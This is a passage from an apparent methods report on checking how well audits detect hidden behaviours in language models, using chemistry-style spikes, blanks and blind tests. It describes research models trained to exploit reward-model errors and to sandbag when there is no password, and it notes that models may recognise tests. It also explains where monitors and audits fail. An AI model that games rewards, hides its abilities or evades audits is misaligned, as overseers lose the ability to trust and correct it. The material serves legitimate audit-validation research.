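Even a carefully matched control may still differ from the network under audit in ways nobody has measured. Chemists avoid much of this problem by adding a known amount of the substance they are measuring, called a spike, to part of the sample itself. They then do not have to imitate the rest of the sample's contents, called its matrix. An auditor who has a network's weights can do something similar by copying the network and planting a known behaviour in the copy.

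### Spike and recovery

The chemist divides a sample in two, adds a spike to one part and measures both. The recovery is the share of the spike that the method reports, for which Burns (2002) gives the formula

(result with spike − result without spike) / amount added.

Suppose a chemist measures 8 micrograms of a pesticide per kilogram in a vegetable sample, adds 12 more, and then measures 17. The reading rose by 9, so the recovery is 9/12, or 75%, and dividing the original result by it gives a corrected value of 10.7. If the legal limit were 10, the correction would put the vegetable over it. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, recommend correcting results for recovery unless there is a specific reason not to. AOAC International, which co-sponsored the guidelines, accepts their scientific principles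 but does not agree with correction as a general policy.

The spike should be at least as large as the amount already present, because recovery is calculated from the difference between two uncertain results and a small spike gives a poor estimate. But a large spike can make a method look better than it is at low levels. Surfaces in the sample or glassware may hold on to a small, fixed quantity of the substance. Recovery could then be close to zero for a trace and almost complete for a large amount, as Thompson and colleagues explain.

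### Standard addition

Standard addition uses spikes to calibrate the instrument in the sample itself. Suppose a chemist adds 0, 1 and 2 units of a substance to three equal portions of a sample and gets signals of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Each added unit raises the signal by 0.20, so the original signal of 0.30 corresponds to 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 units. If each unit raises the signal by 0.30 in clean solvent, a chemist who calibrated with solvent would report only 1.0 unit, because the sample's matrix suppresses a third of the signal. Standard addition corrects for this because the spike and the original substance lose the same share of their signal.

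Suppose that 0.06 of the signal comes from something else in the sample. Only 0.24 comes from the substance, so the true amount is 0.24/0.20 = 1.2 units. The background raises all three signals equally, so the slope is still 0.20 and the points still lie on a straight line. The chemist can't tell from the data that 1.5 is wrong. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Standard additions* (2009) calls the first kind of error rotational, because it tilts the calibration line, and the second translational, because it shifts the whole line. Standard addition corrects only rotational errors, so the chemist has to remove any background separately.

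The signal must also rise in proportion to the amount. The committee advises chemists to establish this when they validate the method, because a useful test on every sample would take too many measurements. They then need only one level of spike, ideally at least five times the original amount. Results are poor when the original amount is less than about four times the smallest amount the method can detect. Otherwise the method loses little precision compared with ordinary calibration, as Ellison and Thompson (2008) found with a mathematical model in *Standard additions*.

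ICH allows standard addition for drugs that the body also makes, provided the instrument's response is linear. A laboratory that uses it for every sample does not have to test plasma from several donors for matrix effects, because each sample has its own calibration.

### Why a spike may behave unlike the native substance

Chemists call a substance native if it was in the sample from the start. A plant may chemically bind a pesticide as it grows, while a spike added in the laboratory stays unbound and is easier to extract. Suppose a method extracts 60% of the native pesticide and 90% of the spike. It would measure 60 units in a sample that contains 100 units of native pesticide, and correcting for the spike's 90% recovery would raise this only to 67.

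Chemists can solve the problem for traces of metal in organic matter by destroying the matrix with strong reagents, which leaves the native metal and the spike in the same form. The same treatment might destroy a pesticide. If the method cannot extract part of the native substance, Thompson and colleagues allow no correction for that part and ask the laboratory to state that it measured only the "available" amount.

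Vitamin D tests may be a real example. *The anomalous behaviour of exogenous 25-hydroxyvitamin D in competitive binding assays* (Carter, Jones and Berry, 2007) reports a survey in which laboratories measured a serum with and without added 25-hydroxyvitamin D3, the main form of the vitamin in blood. The last column gives each method's result divided by its recovery.

| Method | Original serum (nmol/L) | Recovery of the spike (%) | Corrected result (nmol/L) |
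|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols Advantage | 58.9 | 46.4 | 127 |
| IDS RIA | 36.4 | 54.2 | 67 |
| IDS OCTEIA | 47.3 | 78.8 | 60 |
| DiaSorin RIA | 39.2 | 82.1 | 48 |
| DiaSorin Liaison | 36.8 | 81.4 | 45 |
| Liquid chromatography (HPLC) | 42.6 | 112.2 | 38 |
| Mass spectrometry | 34.0 | 111.5 | 30 |

If the spike behaved like the native vitamin, correction should bring the methods' results closer together. Instead, it raises the ratio of the highest result to the lowest from 1.7 to 4.2. Carter and colleagues concluded that neither calibration nor the alcohol that carried the spike seemed to explain the low recoveries. The Nichols test may respond less to added vitamin than to native vitamin, the reverse of the pesticide example. But a strong background signal could also explain its figures, since it would raise the reading for the original serum without changing the recovery.

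A carrier protein holds almost all of the vitamin in blood, and a test has to separate the two before it can measure the vitamin. *Influence of Vitamin D Binding Protein on Accuracy of 25-Hydroxyvitamin D Measurement* lists incomplete separation as a possible reason why results vary. A spike that bound differently from the native vitamin could therefore affect some tests more than others.

Other tests may not have this problem. *Efficacy of two vitamin D immunoassays* (Garnett, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared spiked and native vitamin D2 on two instruments. The Abbott Architect recovered 37–40% of the spike and the Roche Cobas 69–71%. On samples with more than 50 nanomoles per litre of native D2, the median Architect result was 40.9% below mass spectrometry and the median Cobas result was 19.5% above it. Garnett and colleagues conclude that spiked and native D2 behaved similarly. The Architect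 read lower than the Cobas in both comparisons, but the Cobas read too low on the spikes and too high on the native samples. Some of those samples may have contained D3, which the reference values did not include, so the size of the mismatch is unclear.

### Measuring real samples a second time

Drug laboratories prepare their calibration and control samples by adding known amounts of the drug to plasma. ICH warns that plasma from people who have taken the drug may behave differently, because it may contain other medicines, or breakdown products that turn back into the drug. Laboratories therefore measure some of the samples from these people a second time, a check called incurred sample reanalysis.

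Laboratories repeat 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, using the same method on a different day, so a study with 1,600 samples needs 130 repeats. For each one, the laboratory divides the difference between the two results by their mean. At least two thirds of the repeats, or 87 of the 130, must agree to within 20%, or within 30% for tests that rely on a binding reagent such as an antibody. A sample that read 50 the first time and 58 the second differs by 14.8%, so it counts towards the two thirds. ICH also advises laboratories to investigate patterns, such as one patient's samples all failing, even if the study passes.

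This check tests whether results are repeatable, but not whether they are correct. If the same share of a breakdown product turns back into the drug each time, both results will be too high by the same amount.

An auditor can repeat some audits of ordinary networks in the same way, on different days and with new conversations. If a method gives stable scores on networks with planted behaviours but unstable ones on ordinary networks, the planted behaviours have made it look more reliable than it is. The auditor should compare scores instead of verdicts, because a method that never finds anything would give the same verdict every time.

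### A dilution series from one trained copy

To find the weakest behaviour that a method can detect, an auditor needs copies of the audited network that show the behaviour to different degrees. Training each copy separately would be expensive. Instead, the auditor can train one copy and blend its weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the audited network's weights, W₁ is the weights after the auditor has planted the behaviour, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The blended network is the audited network at q = 0 and the fully trained copy at q = 1. If the auditor planted the behaviour with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the others stay fixed, blending is the same as multiplying the adapter's effect by q.

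Wang and colleagues used this blending to make their medical models more lifelike, and they found that the expression rate need not fall in proportion to q. One model with an age bias chose the biased answer on 72–76% of trigger prompts when q was between 0.8 and 1. Its rate fell below their threshold for a usable model only when q was 0.6 or less. Blending also repaired some of the damage from training, and the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's as q fell. A blended copy can therefore differ from the fully trained one in how often it shows the behaviour and in how damaged it is.

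The auditor has to measure the expression rate at every value of q. In the following invented series, a questioning agent and an activation oracle each audit every copy 20 times.

| q | Expression rate (%) | Audits in which the agent reports the behaviour | Audits in which the oracle reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
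| 1 | 71 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the auditor counts a behaviour as detectable if the method reports it in at least 16 of the 20 audits, although blanks provide a better basis for such a threshold. The weakest level the oracle detects is then 8%, at q = 0.4. An auditor who assumed that expression was proportional to q would have put this level at 28%. The agent detects the behaviour at 70% but just misses the threshold at 35%, so its limit lies between those levels. The auditor can narrow the range without further training by testing values of q between 0.6 and 0.8.

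Twenty audits per copy give only a rough estimate of the oracle's detection rate. With 17 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The copies also share one training run, so the auditor should repeat the series with a new random seed and with other behaviours.

If a method compares two models, the auditor should compare the copy containing the planted behaviour with whatever model the real audit will use for comparison, such as the base model that the audited network came from. The auditor should not compare the copy with the original audited network, because the planted behaviour would be the only difference between them and would be much easier to find than a behaviour in a real audit.

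Standard addition would also use the series to estimate how much of the behaviour the audited network already had. Audit methods are poorly suited to this because their responses are rarely proportional to the behaviour's strength. In the invented series, the oracle's results stop rising at q = 0.6, although the expression rate then doubles. Training might also strengthen an existing tendency instead of adding to it independently. And a lie detector that responds to fiction would have the same background error in every copy, which the series could not reveal. The series is more useful for showing how strong a planted behaviour has to be before a method finds it in this host.

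### Behaviours added last and behaviours learned earlier

Auditors usually plant a behaviour after the network has finished its ordinary training. A native behaviour may date from pre-training on a large body of general text, and the later training that turned the network into an assistant may have reshaped it. If planted behaviours are easier to find than native ones, the auditor has the same problem as the chemist with the loose pesticide, and the weakest level detected in the series will make the audit seem more sensitive to native behaviours than it is.

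*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* tests whether it matters when the planting happens. Builders usually train a finished assistant on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour. The paper proposes grafting instead, in which the builder trains the pre-trained network on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. The grafted network's weights are

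pre-trained weights + change from the documents + change from assistant training,

and the network learned neither change on top of the other. This approximates a network that saw the documents before it became an assistant, without the cost of repeating the assistant training.

In the paper, four AuditBench behaviours were planted in two networks by both methods. The table gives averages, on scales from 0 to 100, measured before any training in concealment.

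| Measure | Network | Unmodified | Planted last | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly it shows the behaviour | Qwen3-14B | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Belief that things invented for the documents are real | Qwen3-14B | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Gap between belief in real things and in unrelated made-up ones | Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
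| | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Decisiveness of its preferences | Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

Both methods made the networks believe in the things invented for the documents, but planting last did much more damage to unrelated beliefs. The Qwen networks with behaviours planted last assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, compared with 25% for the grafted networks and 1% for the unmodified network. An audit method could detect this confusion in a control and find nothing like it in a network with a native behaviour.

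To check that grafting imitates earlier learning, the researchers trained one network on the documents first and then gave it assistant training. On several tests of coherent beliefs and preferences, this network's results were closer to those of the grafted version than to those of the version with the behaviour planted last. In OLMo 3, another family of networks, preferences stayed coherent only when the change in weights came from a version that had had no assistant training yet.

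But grafting can weaken the behaviour. Planting it last raised Llama's behaviour score by 47 points, while grafting raised it by only 15, even though the grafted network treated the invented things as real just as firmly. A second stage of training, meant to teach concealment, cut the difference between the two methods from 32 points to 2, possibly because it included some examples of the behaviour. Before comparing the two kinds of spike, an auditor therefore has to match how often they produce the behaviour.

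These measurements cover what the networks believe, prefer and can do, not how easily an audit method finds the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that timing could also matter for detection, since behaviours built into realistic preference training were often harder to read. But neither study includes a native behaviour for comparison.

An auditor can at least measure how much the planting method matters in the network under audit by planting the same behaviour both ways and making a dilution series from each. If an audit method detects the version planted last at an expression rate of 8% but the grafted version only at 30%, the auditor should use 30% as the detection limit. A native behaviour could still be harder to find than either planted version.

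A behaviour the network already has could also be easier to find than a planted one, because training damage may hide the planted one. Wang and colleagues compared two cake-baking models from *The Model Organism Lottery* that showed their behaviour about equally often. The logit lens revealed words related to the behaviour less often in the model that had started to repeat itself in ordinary chat. If a method misses the planted behaviour, the auditor should therefore check the copy for damage before concluding that the method is at fault. If the copy is undamaged, finding nothing in the audited network with that method is weak evidence that the network lacks a behaviour of similar strength.

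Grafting requires the pre-trained version of the network, which an outside auditor may not have. A company auditing its own releases has it, and can reuse a graft. On OLMo 3, the same change in weights kept its advantages when the researchers added it after each of the three stages of assistant training. The company would still have to remeasure the expression rate in every release.

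## Use blanks and decoys, and test the whole audit blind

The dilution series shows how strong a planted behaviour must be for a method to detect it, but the auditor must first set a threshold for which scores count as a detection. A method that flagged every network would detect the behaviour at every strength but be useless. To set the threshold, the auditor needs blanks, which are controls known to lack the behaviour.

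### The limits of blank and detection

A laboratory instrument gives some signal even when a sample contains none of the substance. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain how laboratories allow for this. Staff measure blank samples many times and calculate the limit of blank (LoB):

LoB = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of the blanks

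If the results follow a bell curve, 95% of blank results fall below this limit and the other 5% are false alarms. Staff then measure samples that contain a small known amount and calculate the limit of detection (LoD):

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × standard deviation of the low-level samples

If a sample's average result equals the limit of detection (LoD), 95% of its results will exceed the limit of blank (LoB), and the laboratory will miss it the other 5% of the time.

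Suppose an audit method gives each network a score from 0 to 1 (all numbers here are invented). Blanks average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the LoB is 0.166. Scores for networks with a weak planted behaviour have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the LoD is 0.248. The auditor reports the behaviour whenever a score exceeds 0.166, and can expect to catch 95% of networks whose average score would be 0.248. To turn that score into an expression rate, the auditor finds the copy in the dilution series that averages about 0.248. If that copy shows the behaviour on 12% of prompts, the method's detection limit is about 12%.

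An older shortcut measures only blanks and sets the LoD at their mean plus two standard deviations, which is 0.18 in this example. Armbruster and Pry quote an earlier criticism that this shortcut "defines only the ability to measure nothing". A behaviour with an average score of 0.18 would exceed the LoB only about 61% of the time.

The standard deviation has to cover everything that will vary in real use. Armbruster and Pry recommend that manufacturers use about 60 samples for each limit and at least two instruments and two batches of reagents. An auditor similarly needs many different blank networks, because repeated audits of one blank show only how much the method varies on that network. If scores also vary between blank networks, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the total standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.072 and the LoB rises to 0.219. An auditor who kept the threshold at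 0.166 would wrongly flag about 18% of blanks instead of 5%.

Audit scores often don't follow a bell curve, because many blanks may score exactly zero. The auditor can then set the threshold by ranking the blanks' scores. With 60 blanks, a threshold between the third- and fourth-highest scores leaves 5% of the blanks above it.

### What a few blanks cannot rule out

An auditor who tests 30 blanks and gets no false alarms can claim with 95% confidence only that the method's false-alarm rate is below about 9.5%. A method with that rate would still give 30 clean results in a row about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 blanks without a false alarm, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These numbers assume the blanks are independent, so 59 fine-tuned copies of one base model would not be enough.

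False alarms matter most when the property is rare. Suppose 1% of networks have a hidden loyalty, and a method detects 90% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 networks, it finds 90 of the 100 that have the loyalty and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, and showing that it is that low would take about 330 blanks with no false alarms.

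Searching for several behaviours at once makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor looks for 14 behaviours, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one on a harmless network is 51%.

### Choosing the blanks

Three kinds of blank are useful in a network audit, because each exposes a different source of false alarms.

| Blank | What a false alarm on it suggests | Main weakness |
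|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with the same design and random weights | The finding comes from the input text, the network's design or the audit method | It cannot hold a conversation, so a questioning agent cannot audit it |
| Base model from which the builder made the control | The method responds to something that was there before the planting | It may already have some of the behaviour |
| Copy fine-tuned on harmless data with the control's recipe | The method responds to fine-tuning in general | The builder has to check that it really lacks the behaviour |

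Armbruster and Pry say blanks should be commutable with patients' samples, meaning that they behave the same way in the test. An untrained network differs so much from a trained one that a method could raise no false alarms on it and still raise many on trained networks. The harmlessly fine-tuned copy is a closer match to a model organism. Szablewski and colleagues used another closely matched blank when they looked for submarines in models trained to prefer Italian food.

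Failure on an untrained network is more informative, because anything a method finds there cannot be something the network learned.

### Saliency maps on randomised networks

Researchers have used randomised networks as blanks for years, first with image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

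Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones.

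Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Guided Backprop might have failed the check because of the images used. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore built tasks in which only one of two objects determined the answer, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one, so it passed. They concluded that the check may be too weak to show which of two methods is better. The check is fair only if the correct result for the trained network differs from what a random network would produce.

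The verdict also depends on how the tester compares the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier. For one new method, two measures of similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation stayed at about 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means identical. A third measure, SSIM, fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomisation checks as necessary, but warns that a method can pass them and be useless in practice.

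### Features and probes on randomised networks

Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem on randomised language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which words activated the feature. In the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

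When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance, so the scoring was not simply too generous. A random network still receives the same input for the same word each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and such a feature is easy to explain. The range of words that features responded to did separate the networks. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in random ones they stayed tied to one or a few.

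Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and used their partly random autoencoders as blanks. These blanks even matched the fully trained autoencoders at making targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). A good score therefore does not require a fully trained autoencoder, and the test by Heap and colleagues shows that it does not require a trained language model either.

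Training an autoencoder repeatedly may help tell a trained network from a random one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each from a different random start. About half of the features were stable, meaning that a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. With a random GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, although the features' explanations could still score highly. But an unstable feature is not necessarily spurious, because many of those in trained networks lay in a region of the activations that every run found but split into features differently.

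Some methods nearly pass the test of finding nothing in untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the individual dimensions of three language models. On untrained versions, the method found none in Qwen or Gemma and 11 in Mistral. The test used only one random initialization per model, so it gives little evidence of how much these counts vary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the check into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons. An auditor runs the method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and counts the number k of copies that score at least as high as the trained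 network. The p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, none of which scores as high, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies it cannot fall below 0.048.

The paper applies this test to linear probes. On BERT, an older language model, probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

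A third test, on a small Pythia model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its blanks kept the trained representations of individual words and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the final layers, the trained network did significantly better than the blanks, which is evidence that those layers had learned more about geography.

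As with the probe for x's in a compiled network, a probe that does no better on the trained network than on an untrained one may be detecting something already in the input, such as the word "terrible" in a bad film review. The auditor cannot cite the probe's accuracy as evidence that training taught the network to recognise sentiment.

### A blind audit for a hidden objective

Randomised networks test a single tool, but an audit also depends on the people or agents who choose the prompts, interpret the results and reach a verdict. AuditBench showed that a good tool may not improve the audit. To test the whole process, organisers can give auditors a model without telling them what is in it.

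Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a game. The organisers trained a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from a reward model, a system that grades a chatbot's answers during training. They first taught it that reward models make 52 errors, all invented, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

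Four teams investigated the model. They knew that something was wrong with it but not how the organisers had trained it. Only three of the teams had access to its training data.

The three teams with the data all found the objective, and the team without it failed. The successful teams used several tools, including conversations with the model and sparse autoencoders, but their breakthrough was finding a very small part of the data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model for it. These results fit the view that access to the data was crucial, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without the data.

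The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, looked through the autoencoder features the sentence activated, and found one linked to the revealing documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well. The autoencoder was more useful when the search started from a recipe with unwanted chocolate. A text search returned only more recipes, but the autoencoder turned up features about reward-model errors. Turning those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate.

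Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, partly because a real model's problem may not be traceable to a small part of its training data. The game also had no blank, so while it shows that auditors can find this objective when they know there is something to find, it doesn't measure how often they would accuse a harmless model.

### A blind audit with decoys

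A later game also tested for false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to find models that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. In the final game, one team prepared two sandbagging models and three decoys. The decoys performed normally but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

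To make sure the known answers were right, the organisers required each sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the prompt contained a password, which proved it had the ability. A decoy could score no more than five points below the model it came from. To win outright, the auditors had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every decoy, and support each accusation with evidence the referee could follow.

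In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, question the models and use linear probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three decoys. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on a few correct answers. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. They would have got the same score by accusing every model, and would have got three right by clearing every model.

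Without the decoys, the second phase might have looked like a success. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. An improvement therefore did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the game, adds in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that outside evaluators often lack the access the more promising methods need.

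Taylor and colleagues stress that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates. Three false accusations among three decoys are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. That rate would also apply only to decoys designed to look guilty, which test how well auditors handle misleading evidence. To calculate how many alarms are true, an auditor needs the false-alarm rate on blanks that resemble ordinary networks.

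After the game, the two teams tried more methods together, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues do not count this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers.

### What happens when laboratories know about the test

Both games were blind in that the auditors did not know what the models contained, but the auditors knew they were taking part in a test. Laboratories would call these declared tests. In a blind proficiency test, the sample looks like any other, so the staff do not know it is a test.

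Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent portions of the same blood samples, whose lead content they knew, to up to 42 laboratories. They declared some as tests and disguised others as patient specimens. The laboratories gave unacceptable results for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of sample, and seven passed on the declared samples but would have failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter for patients, though two laboratories had gross discrepancies.

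One likely reason is that laboratories take more care with test samples than with routine ones. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, but measure routine samples only once. Suppose single measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%, and the test allows an error of 10%. About 4.6% of single measurements would fail, but fewer than one in 10,000 averages of four would. Auditors could also take more care with test models. The sandbagging team's first phase allowed 32 working hours per model, so its results would be a poor guide to an audit that lasts an afternoon.

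Knowing about a test can also make people do worse. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, but 22% of the examiners matched at least one to it. Some had assumed there had to be a match. Reported error rates on the same provider's other tests are usually 1% or less, but Scurich and Albright point out that the provider generally designs those tests to be easy for a competent examiner.

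Auditors may make the same assumption if every model in a benchmark has a planted behaviour. Organisers can discourage it by not revealing how many models are blanks and by sometimes supplying only blanks. They also need to decide beforehand how to score "cannot tell". Nearly half of the answers on each of the three harder bullets were inconclusive, and the provider accepted these as correct because they were the most common response.

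A second opinion helps only if it is independent. In the one study of firearms casework that Scurich and Albright found, the odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. A second auditor should therefore reach a verdict before seeing the first auditor's report.

### What auditors and audited models may recognise

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center routinely slips made-up cases into the normal work of six departments. Staff first studied how real evidence arrives in each department so that the made-up cases would look genuine. A company that audits every new model could similarly add test models to the queue, with the same paperwork and deadlines as real releases.

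Auditors could still recognise a test model if it is a copy of a familiar public model, has no plausible history, or repeats recognisable text from its training data. For example, an auditor who sees a model mention PRISM-4, the fictional AI system in some AuditBench training documents, knows that the model is a test and roughly which behaviours to look for. After the audit, the organisers can ask the auditors which models they thought were tests. If the auditors guess much better than chance, the audit was not blind.

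The audited model may recognise the test too, and Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can do so. Hiding the test from the auditors doesn't prevent this, because the model receives the same prompts either way.

Planted behaviours could be easier to detect than native ones. The sandbaggers in the game followed a fixed rule about when to underperform, whereas a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might decide case by case whether a prompt was a test. Taylor and colleagues expect that such a model could be easier to catch if its reasoning revealed the plan, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

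An auditor can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by running the same audit twice, once with typical test prompts and once with prompts taken from ordinary use. If the behaviour appears more often with the ordinary prompts, the rate from the test prompts is too low, possibly because the model recognises the test. If the rates are the same, the model may have recognised both sets of prompts as tests, or neither.

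## Check findings on ordinary networks by independent experiment

Blind tests and decoys show how well an audit works on models prepared for it. To check whether the audit is also right about ordinary networks, an auditor has to find some of the answers by another method. Laboratories do this with a reference method, a procedure too slow or expensive for routine use but accurate enough to be the standard for other methods.

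### Reference methods

One common reference method is isotope dilution mass spectrometry. The chemist adds a known amount of a slightly heavier version of the substance being measured to a patient's sample. Because the matrix affects both versions equally, the chemist can calculate from the ratio of their signals how much of the ordinary version the sample contains.

The laboratory measures patients' samples with both the reference method and the routine test. If the routine test reads too low or too high on average, the laboratory can recalibrate it, but this does not remove the variation between individual samples.

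A commutability study shows only whether two methods disagree in the same way on controls and on real samples. A reference method also shows which of them is wrong. In the cholesterol survey of US veterans' laboratories, a reference method showed that the laboratories measured fresh serum correctly, so the fault lay with the survey samples. But some substances, including ceruloplasmin, have no reference method. The reference method must also not share the routine test's weaknesses, because the same interfering substance can make two antibody tests agree on a wrong result.

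For a network, the closest counterpart is an experiment on behaviour. If an audit method indicates that a phrase in a prompt makes the model flatter the user, the auditor can delete the phrase, run the model many times and count how often it still flatters the user. The count does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's activations.

### Experiments on behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such experiments and used them to test audit tools on ordinary models. Their procedure, CHIVE, starts with prompts mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It then investigates each behaviour by editing the prompt, usually in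 10 to 15 ways, and sampling 30 new responses after each edit. A second language model counts how often the behaviour occurs, always using the same yes-or-no question.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number by the first parameter and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it occurred in 57% of responses. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. The parameter names had evidently misled the model.

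Karvonen and colleagues take the correct answers from the measured effects of the edits, not from the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. The gap allows for chance variation, but some labels can still be wrong. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, an edit that lowers the underlying rate from 65% to 35% would be labelled false about 11% of the time. They therefore repeated the edits and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up. They also dropped claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller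 model from Alibaba.

This reference method is fairly cheap, at about $1.90 per investigation in charges for the investigating model. It only works for frequent behaviours that editing the prompt can switch on or off.

### How much the tools helped

The test resembles Pando's, with a language model as the predictor. The predictor reads the conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward.

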